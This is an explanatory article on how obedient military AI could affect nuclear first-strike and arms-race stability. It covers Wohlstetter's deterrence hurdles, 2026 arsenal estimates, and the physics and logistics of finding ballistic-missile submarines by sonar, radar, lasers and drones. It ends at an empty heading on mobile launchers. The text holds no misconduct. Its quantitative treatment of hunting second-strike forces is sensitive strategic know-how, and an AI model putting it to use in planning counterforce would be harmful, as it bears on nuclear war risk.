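# Nuclear and arms race stability when militaries have advanced AI that obeys them

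## Nuclear stability and the assumption that AI obeys

In the study of nuclear war, strategic stability means that neither of two armed rivals has a strong reason to start or provoke a war. It rests on deterrence, which is the use of a threat of retaliation to dissuade an adversary from attacking. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) might weaken that threat. Popular discussion usually concerns machines that launch missiles against their owners' wishes. A narrower and in some ways harder question is whether AI that does exactly what its commanders direct could still make nuclear war or an arms race more likely.

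### Deterrence by retaliation

A state deters a nuclear attack when the attacker expects unacceptable damage in return. This requires second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict that damage. A state can own a large arsenal without having this capability. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued against the view, held by many writers in the 1950s, that deterrence followed automatically once both sides had the bomb.

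Wohlstetter took his example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would arrive. Wohlstetter supposed that the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being in the bomb crater. He estimated about a one-in-a-million chance that one of them would survive the attack aimed at it. Any bomber in the air would still have to fly through an alert air defence.

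Survival is one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force must:

- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without dangerous accidents or false alarms;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- allow leaders to decide on retaliation and to send the order;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel for the mission;
- get through the enemy's active defences;
- destroy its targets in spite of shelters, dispersal and evacuation.

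The attacker can study all six and put its effort where the victim is weakest.

A hypothetical example shows why the survival of warheads matters more than their number. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles, all in silos, with ten warheads on every missile. An attacker could aim two warheads at each enemy silo using only 20 missiles. It would keep 80 in reserve, while the victim may have almost none of its 1,000 warheads left. If each missile carried one warhead instead, the same attack would take 200 missiles, and the attacker has only 100. Firing all of them, two to a silo, would destroy at most 50 silos and leave the attacker with no missiles, while the victim would still have at least 50. Each state would have a tenth as many warheads as in the first case, but far less to fear from a surprise attack.

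Many missiles carry several warheads that can each strike a separate target (MIRVs, for "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles"). One such missile could destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. Leaders who fear that loss may face pressure to pre-empt, which means to strike because they believe an enemy attack is imminent.

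A silo is a hardened underground shaft that protects a missile only if enemy warheads miss by a wide enough margin. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, observe that better accuracy removed most of this protection long ago. Bombers need to be in the air when the attack lands, which is expensive to arrange. By Wohlstetter's figures, American bombers in 1956 flew an average of 31 hours a month, or about four per cent of the time. The remaining method is concealment. Ballistic-missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and hide in the ocean, while mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles, move and hide on land. Neither could survive a direct hit, so they are safe only as long as the enemy does not know where they are. This depends on the limits of the enemy's sensors and of its ability to interpret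 their data.

### The arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest awaited dismantlement. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert. These estimates are less certain than they used to be because New START, the last treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

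| State | Stockpiled warheads | Ballistic-missile submarines | Land-based missiles | Nuclear-capable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 13, with up to 208 missiles | 324 intercontinental launchers, in silos and mobile | 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 14, with up to 280 missiles | 400 intercontinental missiles, all in silos | 65 bombers, plus fighters with about 200 bombs |
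| China | 620 | 6, with up to 72 missiles | 475 intercontinental launchers, in silos and mobile; 300 of intermediate range, a third with a nuclear role | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 4, with up to 64 missiles | None | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 4, with up to 64 missiles | None | None |
| India | 190 | 3 possibly operational | 88 launchers | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | None | 126 launchers | 36 |
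| Israel | 90 | None; 5 other submarines may carry nuclear cruise missiles | 50 launchers | About 50 |
| North Korea | 60 | None operational | Short to intercontinental range, total uncertain | None listed |

*Estimates for January 2026 from Kristensen and Korda. Many of the shorter-range missiles and most of the aircraft can also carry conventional weapons.*

Nuclear-armed states differ in how much they rely on submarines to hide their warheads. The United States has about 970 of its roughly 1,370 ballistic missile warheads on submarines, or seven in ten. Russia has about 704 of 1,596 on submarines, or 44 percent, and relies more on land-based missiles, for which the estimate does not separate silos from mobile launchers. The United Kingdom relies entirely on submarines. It keeps at least one on patrol at all times, with about 40 warheads aboard. If the British government lost confidence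 that this submarine could stay hidden, it would have no other nuclear force to fall back on. France also has aircraft, but most of its warheads are for submarines.

China's nuclear force is changing fastest. It has 320 silo launchers for the DF-31B missile, more than for any other Chinese long-range missile, and 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. Most of its warheads are probably still stored away from the missiles, although Kristensen and Korda think perhaps 34 were with operational forces in January 2026. India may have begun sending about a dozen warheads to sea on a single submarine. Pakistan and North Korea have no sea-based nuclear force in service and would rely mainly on land-based missiles to retaliate.

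### First-strike stability and arms race stability

First-strike stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) calls it the essence of strategic stability, and he cites Wohlstetter's essay and the economist Thomas Schelling's 1959 article "Surprise Attack and Disarmament" for the concept. A government may still choose to fight over something it cares about enough, but fear of the other side striking first gives neither side a reason to start a war.

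The condition has to hold for both sides. A state whose own missiles are safe can still be in danger if its rival's are not, because the rival may fire early for fear of losing them. Geist and Lohn use "first-strike stability" more narrowly, to mean stability against surprise attacks, and use "crisis stability" to mean stability against escalation in a confrontation like the one over Cuba in 1962. They separate the two because the remedies can conflict. The threat of large, automatic retaliation is the best deterrent to a surprise attack but, in their words, "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis.

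Arms race stability is the condition in which neither side has a strong incentive to build more or new weapons in response to the other. The idea comes partly from Wohlstetter's essay, where he objected to scattering bombers over more bases because each new base would cost the defender far more than one extra weapon would cost the attacker. Strategists now express this comparison as a cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each unit of the other side's spending. When cancelling is cheap, one side's purchases give the other a reason to buy weapons in response. Geist and Lohn instead define arms race stability as the absence of exploitable inequalities in military capability.

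Relations between the United States and Russia show that the first kind of stability can exist without the second. In 2015 Russian television revealed a plan for a nuclear-powered torpedo with an enormous thermonuclear warhead, meant to cross an ocean and destroy coastal targets. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. Geist and Lohn read the plan as a response to American missile defences and to American counterforce, the targeting of an enemy's weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. Even without the torpedo, an American president who ordered a surprise attack in January 2026 would have risked retaliation with whatever survived of some 1,600 Russian warheads on missiles, many of them at sea, and would have had little to gain by going first. Russia still built the weapon. It claimed a test of the torpedo, now called Poseidon, in October 2025, and in November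 launched a submarine designed to carry it.

Equal forces can also be unstable. The two invented states with ten warheads on every missile are exactly equal, yet in a crisis each would have a strong reason to fire first.

Efforts to secure one kind of stability can also damage the other. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on Wohlstetter's essay, accepted his point that deterrence depends on the forces that would survive an attack, and concluded that American strength must therefore be "overwhelming". A rival watching such a build-up cannot easily tell whether it is meant to protect against an attack or to prepare for one.

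### What the assumption of obedience leaves out

Controllable AI is AI that reliably does what its authorised human operators direct, though it can still be mistaken about the world. Discussions of military AI often fail to separate whether the system obeys, whether it is accurate, and whether the people directing it choose well.

The assumption of controllable AI rules out strikes that nobody ordered, but it doesn't rule out the AI's mistakes or a government's decision to attack. Suppose a military has a system that searches satellite images for mobile launchers, and its commander has told it to report what it finds. If the system passes the coordinates to a missile battery and triggers a strike that nobody ordered, it has disobeyed. If it reports a timber lorry as a launcher, it has obeyed but made a mistake. If it correctly reports a launcher and the government then decides to destroy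 it during a crisis, the system has worked as intended and the danger comes from the government's decision.

In a famous false alarm in 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko indicated an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. As Horowitz points out, the episode did not involve machine learning. The system was inaccurate rather than disobedient, so perfect obedience would not have prevented the false alarm.

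Several participants in the workshops behind Geist and Lohn's paper worried that an adversary could hack an AI system, corrupt its training data, or manipulate its inputs. The assumption that AI obeys its authorised operators rules out an enemy taking over the system, but not an enemy fooling it with decoys, because a fooled system is still obedient.

The assumption also does not cover what the other side believes. A government may know that its tracking system will never act without orders and that it has no plan to give such orders. Its rival knows neither, and knowing the first would do little to reassure it, because a system that reliably carries out orders will carry out an order to attack.

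The assumption that AI obeys does not describe present systems. Horowitz identifies the fear that AI in critical systems may be hard to validate fully as a key obstacle to the American military's adoption of it. Commanders who doubt a system will hesitate to build a war plan on it, and assuming obedience removes part of their reason for hesitating. The assumption therefore removes some dangers and may increase others.

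### The RAND workshops and three routes to instability

Nuclear planners were considering obedient AI well before the present wave of research. In the late 1980s, an American project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment aimed to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile launchers. B-2 bomber crews would have carried out the plans, and the software would not have controlled any weapons. Geist and Lohn judge that this project and the systems planned around it, had they worked, would have severely challenged the survivability of the Soviet arsenal. Soviet leaders reportedly considered a fully automatic retaliation system but settled on one that kept a human in the loop.

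Three workshops held in May and June 2017 by RAND, an American research organisation, did much to shape the question in its current form. Each brought together 15 to 19 specialists in nuclear security and in AI to consider the years up to 2040. Geist and Lohn published the results in April 2018. In its press release for the paper, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), the RAND Corporation played down doomsday machines and saw the danger in AI's potential to encourage humans to take apocalyptic risks. Lohn and Geist (2018) likewise wrote in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controlled a nuclear weapon.

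The participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could seriously harm stability, but they disagreed about how. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could let a state track and target its enemy's retaliatory forces. A second group, including a prominent expert on neural networks that generate fake examples, replied that states could use similar methods to deceive the trackers. Others doubted that there would ever be enough data to tell real launchers from decoys. The workshops were held nine years ago and had about fifty places, filled by invitation, so these opinions are better evidence of where the disagreements lie than of who was right. Geist and Lohn thought that a tracking system might not have to work to harm stability, because it is already destabilising if a rival believes it is capable.

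Obedient AI could affect stability in three ways, each involving a different part of Wohlstetter's list. It could help find hidden forces by combining data from many sensors quickly enough to locate submarines and mobile launchers, which would then not survive the attack. It could help block retaliation by improving missile defences or by supporting attacks on the nuclear command system, which consists of the sensors, communications and procedures leaders use to learn of an attack and order nuclear use. It could also speed up decisions. Horowitz describes how governments that expect war to move at machine speed may adopt riskier arrangements such as launch on warning, which means retaliating after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land.

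Each route also has a stabilising side. Geist and Lohn's workshops considered an AI adviser that might reduce human error in a crisis. Better analysis of an adversary's movements could also show a frightened government that no attack was coming. Kristensen and Korda report that AI in today's nuclear command systems is commonly assumed to do mainly supporting work, such as predictive maintenance, training simulation and routine monitoring, although secrecy in all nine nuclear-armed states makes this hard to confirm. The first route faces its hardest test at sea, where the United States keeps most of its deployed missile warheads and the United Kingdom keeps all of its own.

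## Finding ballistic-missile submarines

Most antisubmarine warfare protects ships and coasts from attack submarines, which carry torpedoes and cruise missiles. Strategic antisubmarine warfare instead aims to find and threaten an enemy's ballistic-missile submarines. These steel vessels are about 170 metres long and 13 metres across, and they move slowly at depth on patrol. Radio waves and light fade quickly in seawater, so hunters rely mostly on sound. AI could help them pick faint signals out of noise, combine reports from many sensors and steer underwater drones. How much it would help depends on which step of the hunt limits them most.

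### From detection to destruction

A hunter must first detect a submarine, which means deciding that a sensor's data contain a signal and not just noise. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) describes the two possible errors, missing a real submarine and raising a false alarm. More sensitive software misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms. In a wide search, false alarms can overwhelm the operators, because the software makes thousands or millions of decisions every hour and submarines are rare. Suppose that 32,000 sensors each make one decision a minute, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. Operators would face about 46 false alarms a day. If the chance were one in ten thousand, they would face about 4,600 a day, while perhaps ten real submarines were at sea.

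The hunter then has to classify each contact, which might be a merchant ship, an attack submarine or a decoy. Neural networks have become very good at classifying sounds, but they need examples to train on, and a navy may have few good recordings of its enemy's newest submarines.

Tracking means keeping an up-to-date estimate of where the submarine is. One hour after the last contact, a submarine that can move at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After six hours, the circle covers about 11,300 square kilometres. New contacts shrink it again, but only if the software matches them to the right submarine. A run of false alarms can look like the path of a submarine that does not exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that once false alarms become dense enough, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. Better algorithms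 could allow tracking with more false alarms, but they could not make up for sensors that were too poor.

A disarming strike would have to destroy every submarine at nearly the same moment, because a government that lost one could order the others to fire. The attacker would therefore need to keep tracking each submarine it found until it had found the last one. Attack submarines that had followed their targets could sink them, but firing would make the attack submarines easier to detect. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, points out that sonar or radar could detect US submarines once they began launching missiles or torpedoes.

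### Passive and active sonar

Passive sonar picks up the sound that a submarine makes, mainly from its machinery and propeller. Engineers predict its performance with the sonar equation, which in its standard textbook form is:

SE = SL − TL − (NL − DI) − DT

All the terms are in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels is a tenfold difference in power and 20 decibels a hundredfold difference.

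- SE, the signal excess, is how far the signal exceeds what the system needs. Detection becomes likely when it is above zero.
- SL, the source level, is how loud the submarine is.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sensor.
- NL, the noise level, is the background noise of the sea.
- DI, the directivity index, is how much noise the sensor array rejects by picking out sound from one direction.
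- DT, the detection threshold, is how far the signal must stand out for the system to report it at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

In an invented example, the source level is 120 decibels, the noise level is 70, the directivity index is 20 and the threshold is zero. The signal can then lose 70 decibels on the way and still be detectable. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the loss is 20 times the logarithm of the distance in metres, so the range is about 3.2 kilometres. Software that lowered the threshold by 6 decibels would double that range. A submarine that became 10 decibels quieter would cut the original range to 1 kilometre.

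AI can mainly improve the last two terms, by recognising weaker signals and making better use of the array. It cannot change how loud the submarine is or how far sound travels through the water. Stefanick finds that the most successful uses of neural networks in submarine detection combine them with ocean physics and conventional signal processing. In published tests, they still perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise, as it usually is with a quiet submarine.

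Researchers connected with the Chinese navy estimated how far away American equipment could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. They modelled a sonar array towed behind a ship and a much longer seabed array like those the United States built for its Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS). Broadband detection uses sound across many frequencies, while narrowband detection uses steady tones from particular machines.

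| Sensor | Method | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed array | Broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Towed array | Narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Seabed array | Broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Seabed array | Narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

*Estimates by Chinese researchers, as reported by Stefanick.*

The ranges vary so widely because conditions in the sea vary. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Off Hainan Island, where the seabed slopes steeply, a small change of direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. Differences of this size can affect the range more than decades of work on quieter submarines. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) projects that warming oceans will alter how sound travels and so how well submarines can hide.

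Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo. Its equation doubles the transmission loss, because the sound travels out and back, and adds the target strength (TS), which measures how well the submarine reflects sound:

SE = SL − 2TL + TS − (NL − DI) − DT

Here SL is the loudness of the pulse, so quieting the submarine does not help. In the Yellow Sea, one active sonar has a range of 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the sonar's depth, and some systems reach further. Submarine builders use coatings that absorb the pulse, and a submarine can in principle also transmit sound that partly cancels the echo. The searcher's larger problem is that a submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, and can then move off. Separating the transmitter from silent receivers keeps the receivers hidden, but the pulse still warns the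 submarine. AI could help to distinguish a submarine's echoes from those of the seabed, but the submarine would still hear the pulse.

### Magnetic, radar and laser detection

A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft can detect the distortion at about one kilometre, which is enough to confirm a suspected submarine but not to search an ocean. Some developers claim that new quantum magnetometers could detect a missile submarine at 6 kilometres. That would require 216 times the sensitivity needed at one kilometre, because the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. Software could help to separate the submarine from natural variations in the field, but Stefanick notes that a more sensitive instrument is also easier to fool with a decoy that imitates the distortion. The electric field around a hull is detectable only within tens of metres.

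Radar does not penetrate far into seawater, but it might reveal a submarine indirectly, because the hull leaves a turbulent wake that can spread upward and change the pattern of waves on the surface. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines many radar echoes into a detailed image, works from satellites, at night and through cloud, so distance is less of an obstacle than the submarine's depth. American and Soviet scientists worked on the idea from the 1970s, and Chinese researchers have more recently confirmed in simulations that some wakes should be visible. The chance of seeing one drops sharply when the wind is strong or the submarine is slow or deep, and missile submarines on patrol are both. AI could search more images for faint patterns, but it might also find many that submarines did not cause.

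A laser can reach the upper layers of the ocean, and a Chinese satellite project called Guanlan would use one to study them. Its scientists described the project as a step towards a "transparent ocean", which alarmed some Western analysts. Stefanick calculates that, because a satellite travels about 7,000 metres every second, the laser would have to fire some 2,000 times a second to put three pulses on a submarine hull 10 metres wide. At one joule a pulse, roughly the least that would return a usable signal, it would need about 2 kilowatts of power. Even if it swept a strip 100 metres wide, one satellite would have to spend about 165 days over the patrol area to cover 10 million square kilometres once. Cloud, which covers between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, would interrupt the search. Any other object about 10 metres across could produce a false contact. AI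 might discard some of these, but it could not detect submarines where thick cloud blocked the laser.

### Trailing by underwater drones

An attacker that could follow each submarine from port would not have to search for it. Crewed attack submarines can do this, but there are few of them, so a large fleet of cheap underwater drones is an obvious alternative. AI would matter more for trailing submarines than for magnetic or laser detection, because a drone would have to navigate around reefs and fishing nets, avoid the enemy and interpret faint sounds without a crew.

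Energy would still limit a drone trailing a submarine. A study from China's Dalian Naval Academy modelled a large drone with an improved power system and found that it could travel for about 30 hours at 19 kilometres an hour, covering 560 kilometres, or for about 12 days at 9.3 kilometres an hour, covering about 2,780. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so a single follower has to manoeuvre to work out the distance, which takes speed and endurance that drones lack. Diesel engines would extend the range but make the drone easy to hear. A drone with a small reactor would need the quieting of a modern submarine and would cost nearly as much.

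Drones could trail a submarine in relays, each handing it over to another before its own battery ran down. They would have to contact one another covertly, and Stefanick generously assumes they could do this over 10 kilometres. Since the submarine chooses its own route, he spaces the drones 10 kilometres apart across 10 million square kilometres, which takes about 100,000 drones, not counting those in transit or under repair. A group that moved with the submarine could be much smaller, but fresh drones would still have to reach it in mid-ocean without being heard.

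An attacker that attached a tag to a submarine's hull would not need to follow the submarine. But the defender could also notice any signal strong enough for the attacker to pick up, and navies can inspect hulls before a patrol.

### How many sensors would cover an ocean

Suppose an attacker tried instead to watch 10 million square kilometres of ocean, an area slightly larger than the United States, with fixed sensors. The number it needs is the total area divided by the area that one sensor covers:

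N = A / πr²

A sensor that detects submarines within 10 kilometres covers 314 square kilometres, so about 32,000 sensors would be enough. If the range is only 2 kilometres, each sensor covers 12.6 square kilometres, and the number needed rises 25-fold to about 800,000.

The calculation treats the ocean as flat and assumes that every sensor detects every submarine inside its circle and nothing outside it. It ignores false alarms, breakdowns, decoys and changes in range with the weather. It also ignores the gaps between circles. Covering them would take about a fifth more sensors even in the most efficient pattern, raising the two totals to roughly 38,000 and 960,000. Every sensor would also need power and a way to report what it detects, which is difficult from the deep ocean.

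Small improvements in detection can greatly reduce these totals. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, a gain of 6 decibels doubles the detection range and cuts the number of sensors from 32,000 to 8,000. This may be the strongest case for AI in undersea search, although making a submarine 6 decibels quieter would cancel the gain.

Watching a narrow passage takes far fewer sensors than watching the open ocean. Spanning the Miyako Strait with a single line of sensors would take 13 if each had a range of 10 kilometres, or 63 if each had a range of 2 kilometres. A submarine that has to pass through a strait to reach its patrol area is therefore much easier to find than one whose port opens onto an ocean.

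Moving hunters cover more water than fixed sensors, but the search takes time. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines looking for five missile submarines in a protected area of 3 million square kilometres. Each attack submarine detects everything within 10 kilometres and travels at 10 kilometres an hour, so it sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. The Americans already know which fifth of the area holds each target, and they send two attack submarines to each fifth. If the targets stayed still, searching the whole area would take 63 days.

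A moving target can slip into water that the hunters have already searched. Under the usual model of random search, the chance of having found it after time t is:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−wvt/A)

Here w is the width that a hunter sweeps, v is its speed and A is the area assigned to it. The chance of having found a given submarine reaches 95 per cent after roughly 180 days, about three times as long as a full sweep takes, and never quite reaches 100. The chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180. These figures hold only if nobody interferes with the hunters and they raise no false alarms. Stefanick concludes that the most plausible course for an attacker is to begin trailing the submarines in peacetime.

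### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The US Navy found and trailed Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, long before modern AI. In March 1978, Norwegian intelligence and American satellites showed that one was probably about to leave the Kola Peninsula, in Russia's far north-west. The operators of a seabed array off Norway were alerted, and the array picked up the submarine as it rounded the North Cape. The attack submarine USS *Batfish*, towing a sonar array 335 metres long, intercepted it in the Norwegian Sea and began to trail it. This account comes from the Submarine Force Museum, which drew on a heavily censored report that the navy later released.

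*Batfish* was part of a larger effort. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) argue that American intelligence had important and under-appreciated success in tracking both submarines and mobile missiles, and that second-strike forces have been much more vulnerable than most analysts believe. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told Ford and Rosenberg (2005) that the navy could "do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines "and know exactly where they were". Their paper, *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, describes a strategy that explicitly targeted these submarines to put pressure on Moscow.

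Geography made this possible. Soviet submarines based in the north had to pass Norway and then cross the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to reach the open Atlantic. According to the Naval Submarine League, the United States covered that gap with a SOSUS array, which had a shore station in Iceland from 1966. The noise of Soviet submarines mattered as much as geography. According to a history quoted in *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), the strategy worked only while the submarines were noisy and patrolled in open seas, and while the Soviets did not know how often the Americans were following them.

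All three conditions weakened. Soviet crews slowed down near seabed arrays, hid beside noisy merchant ships and changed course to check for followers, according to a source reproduced in IUSSCAA's *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS*. The Soviet navy also kept more of its missile submarines near home, in areas that its ships and aircraft could defend, which Western analysts called bastions. *Soviet Submarine Plans Hidden in Plain Sight*, published by the American naval research centre CNA, recounts that CNA analysts inferred this plan from Soviet writings, but the US Navy resisted the idea until its own secret intelligence supported it. By 1985 the head of the US Navy expected Soviet missile submarines to shelter under the Arctic ice, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *No Bastions for the Bear* (1985).

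Much of this evidence comes from people who ran the programmes or from redacted documents. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises Long and Green's research but predicts that critics will object to how often they write "likely" or "could have". The programmes were also never tested by having to sink all the submarines at once. Still, the record shows that a navy can lose much of its concealment without realising it. US missile submarines could be tracked too. Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) describes a Soviet attack submarine that followed one for six days, reportedly without sonar. But in 1972 the CIA thought Soviet commanders probably considered trailing Western missile submarines unworkable.

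### Why exposure differs today

According to Cote (2019), whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose submarines they are, who is hunting them and where. American missile submarines are the best placed to hide. They leave port for the open Atlantic or Pacific, where they can use tens of millions of square kilometres, and the Ohio class is probably the quietest in the world. The US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called them "virtually undetectable" on patrol (quoted in Defense One, 2020). That is a government's assessment of its own force, but a 2009 collision in the Atlantic between two missile submarines, the British *Vanguard* and the French *Triomphant*, suggests that quiet submarines can come very close to each other without detecting it.

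Russian missile submarines probably patrol in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, which together cover about 3 million square kilometres. The submarines are much quieter than their Cold War predecessors. American naval intelligence judged the new Borei class only slightly noisier than Russia's Severodvinsk attack submarine, which an American general described in 2021 as nearly on a par with American attack submarines. Their bases have become more exposed since Finland joined NATO, because the most sensitive northern bases are now within 200 kilometres of the alliance's territory.

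Chinese missile submarines have a similar amount of room in the seas near China, but they are probably noisier, though how much noisier is uncertain. In 2009 American naval intelligence rated China's Jin class as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, while one Chinese source claimed that the Jin matched the American Los Angeles class, which was about as detectable as the Akula. To reach the open Pacific, Chinese submarines must pass through straits that the United States and its allies can watch. But a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the submarines were quiet enough that the navy could not be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun. He wanted American submarines to follow each one from the start of its patrol.

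Britain may have only one ballistic-missile submarine on patrol at a time. An attacker that destroyed the others in port would have only that one left to find, so trailing it successfully could be enough to threaten the whole fleet.

### Quieting, decoys and protected waters

The side whose submarines are being hunted can respond at every step. Stefanick argues that new technology will help that side more than the hunters, and that missile submarines are therefore likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for 20 years and beyond.

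Builders make submarines quieter by mounting machinery so that less vibration reaches the hull and by improving propellers. These measures are reaching their limit, since there is little to gain from making a submarine much quieter than the sea around it. Shipping is also adding to the background noise, which has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade in the Barents Sea. Commanders can still keep their submarines slow and deep, but there is now more to gain from confusing or threatening the forces hunting them.

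A navy can make a simple decoy by recording one of its own submarines and playing the sound through an underwater loudspeaker. In shallow water the higher frequencies fade over distance, which makes the imitation harder to tell from the original. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised a large drone called Surrogat that would imitate a submarine, lay false trails and travel up to 1,400 kilometres, but its performance is unknown. Each false contact that a hunter stops to investigate lengthens the search. Jamming can hide real signals, insert false ones or disrupt the links between sensors. AI could generate more convincing false signals, although Stefanick expects an improvement rather than a revolution because ordinary recordings already work well.

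Forces that hunt for submarines in an adversary's protected waters are themselves at risk. Russia has reportedly been developing a seabed sonar system called Harmony, and in 2017 Chinese media reported a plan to spend about $300 million on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Near its coast, a defender can connect sensors by cable, recharge drones and fly patrol aircraft protected by its air defences. It can also lay remote-controlled mines and use active sonar freely, since it doesn't need to hide. Because the defender can collect years of data on local sounds, the same AI methods may work better for it than for the intruder.

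The contest becomes a race between two searches. If the hunter finds its target at an average rate h, and the defender finds the hunter at an average rate d, the chance that the defender succeeds first is:

d / (d + h)

The defender wins the race 80 per cent of the time if its rate is four times the hunter's, and more sensors raise that rate directly. A hunter already trailing a missile submarine is still at risk, because the submarine can lead it through a field of its own side's sensors, a method the CIA called "delousing".

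The attack submarines that hunt missile submarines would also have other missions. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, but only 50 in service in 2022. Sending ten against China's missile submarines and ten against Russia's would take 40 per cent of that fleet, when the navy might need it to defend Taiwan or protect aircraft carriers. The defender's ships and aircraft also cannot fight elsewhere while they guard a bastion.

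### Whether AI could make the seas transparent

Others expect the advantage to shift to the hunters. An Australian National University study, summarised in the university's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), concluded that the advantages of missile submarines were "likely to evaporate" over about 30 years. Asia Times reports a forecast by the analyst David Stupples that AI and new sensors could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s, as radar once did for the skies. It also reports Chinese articles claiming that an AI-assisted system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reply that this would take several layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds.

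In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces linked their communications near Vladivostok and shared tracks and ocean data in real time during antisubmarine drills. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* treats the exercise as an early demonstration of a five-layer automated network that China plans to extend across several seas. Chinese state media said the goal was to leave deep-diving submarines nowhere to hide, but this does not show how often the network would find one. Horowitz (2026), testifying in March 2026 on China's underwater drones and its "Transparent Oceans" programme, called his conclusions tentative because so little information was public. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that most claims of rapid progress came from China and that many were speculative.

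The newest technical assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. His view agrees with Stefanick's and with the sonar equation, in which software changes only some of the terms.

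Both forecasts would be less reliable if AI accelerated research itself. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) propose a thought experiment, rather than a prediction, in which by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at today's pace, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. The blogger pimpale gives a more detailed scenario in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, arguing that a country with a sufficient lead in AI might achieve a disarming capability in two to five years. If that country launched a surprise attack in peacetime, it would have to find only the handful of submarines then at sea.

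Faster research would not change how magnetic fields weaken with distance or how much light a cloud blocks, though it might reveal an effect nobody has thought to measure. Researchers would also have to test new sensors at sea, through different seasons and against quiet submarines. Pimpale accepts that even an extremely capable AI would eventually have to wait for experiments. Building tens of thousands of sensors would then take time and be hard to hide, giving the other side a chance to respond with decoys and jamming.

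The weaker point in Stefanick's forecast is his assumption that the United States and its rivals will improve at about the same pace. If one of them gained a long lead in AI, its rivals might not know which signals to disguise. American submarines would probably remain hard to find even if detection improved considerably, because an enemy would still have to search an enormous area. A smaller improvement could endanger Chinese and Russian submarines, which depend more on the defences around them. If Beijing or Moscow saw its rival gain such a lead, it would also have little direct evidence that its submarines were safe, because a crew that detects no follower may still have a very quiet one behind it.

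## Finding mobile missiles on land

Light and radar waves travel much further through air than through seawater, so a missile launcher on land is easier to detect than a submarine. But it is harder to recognise, because it is a large lorry among many others. An attacker has to identify it, track it and hit it before it drives away. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is undermining states' ability to hide their arsenals. By 2020 the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020).

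### How launchers hide

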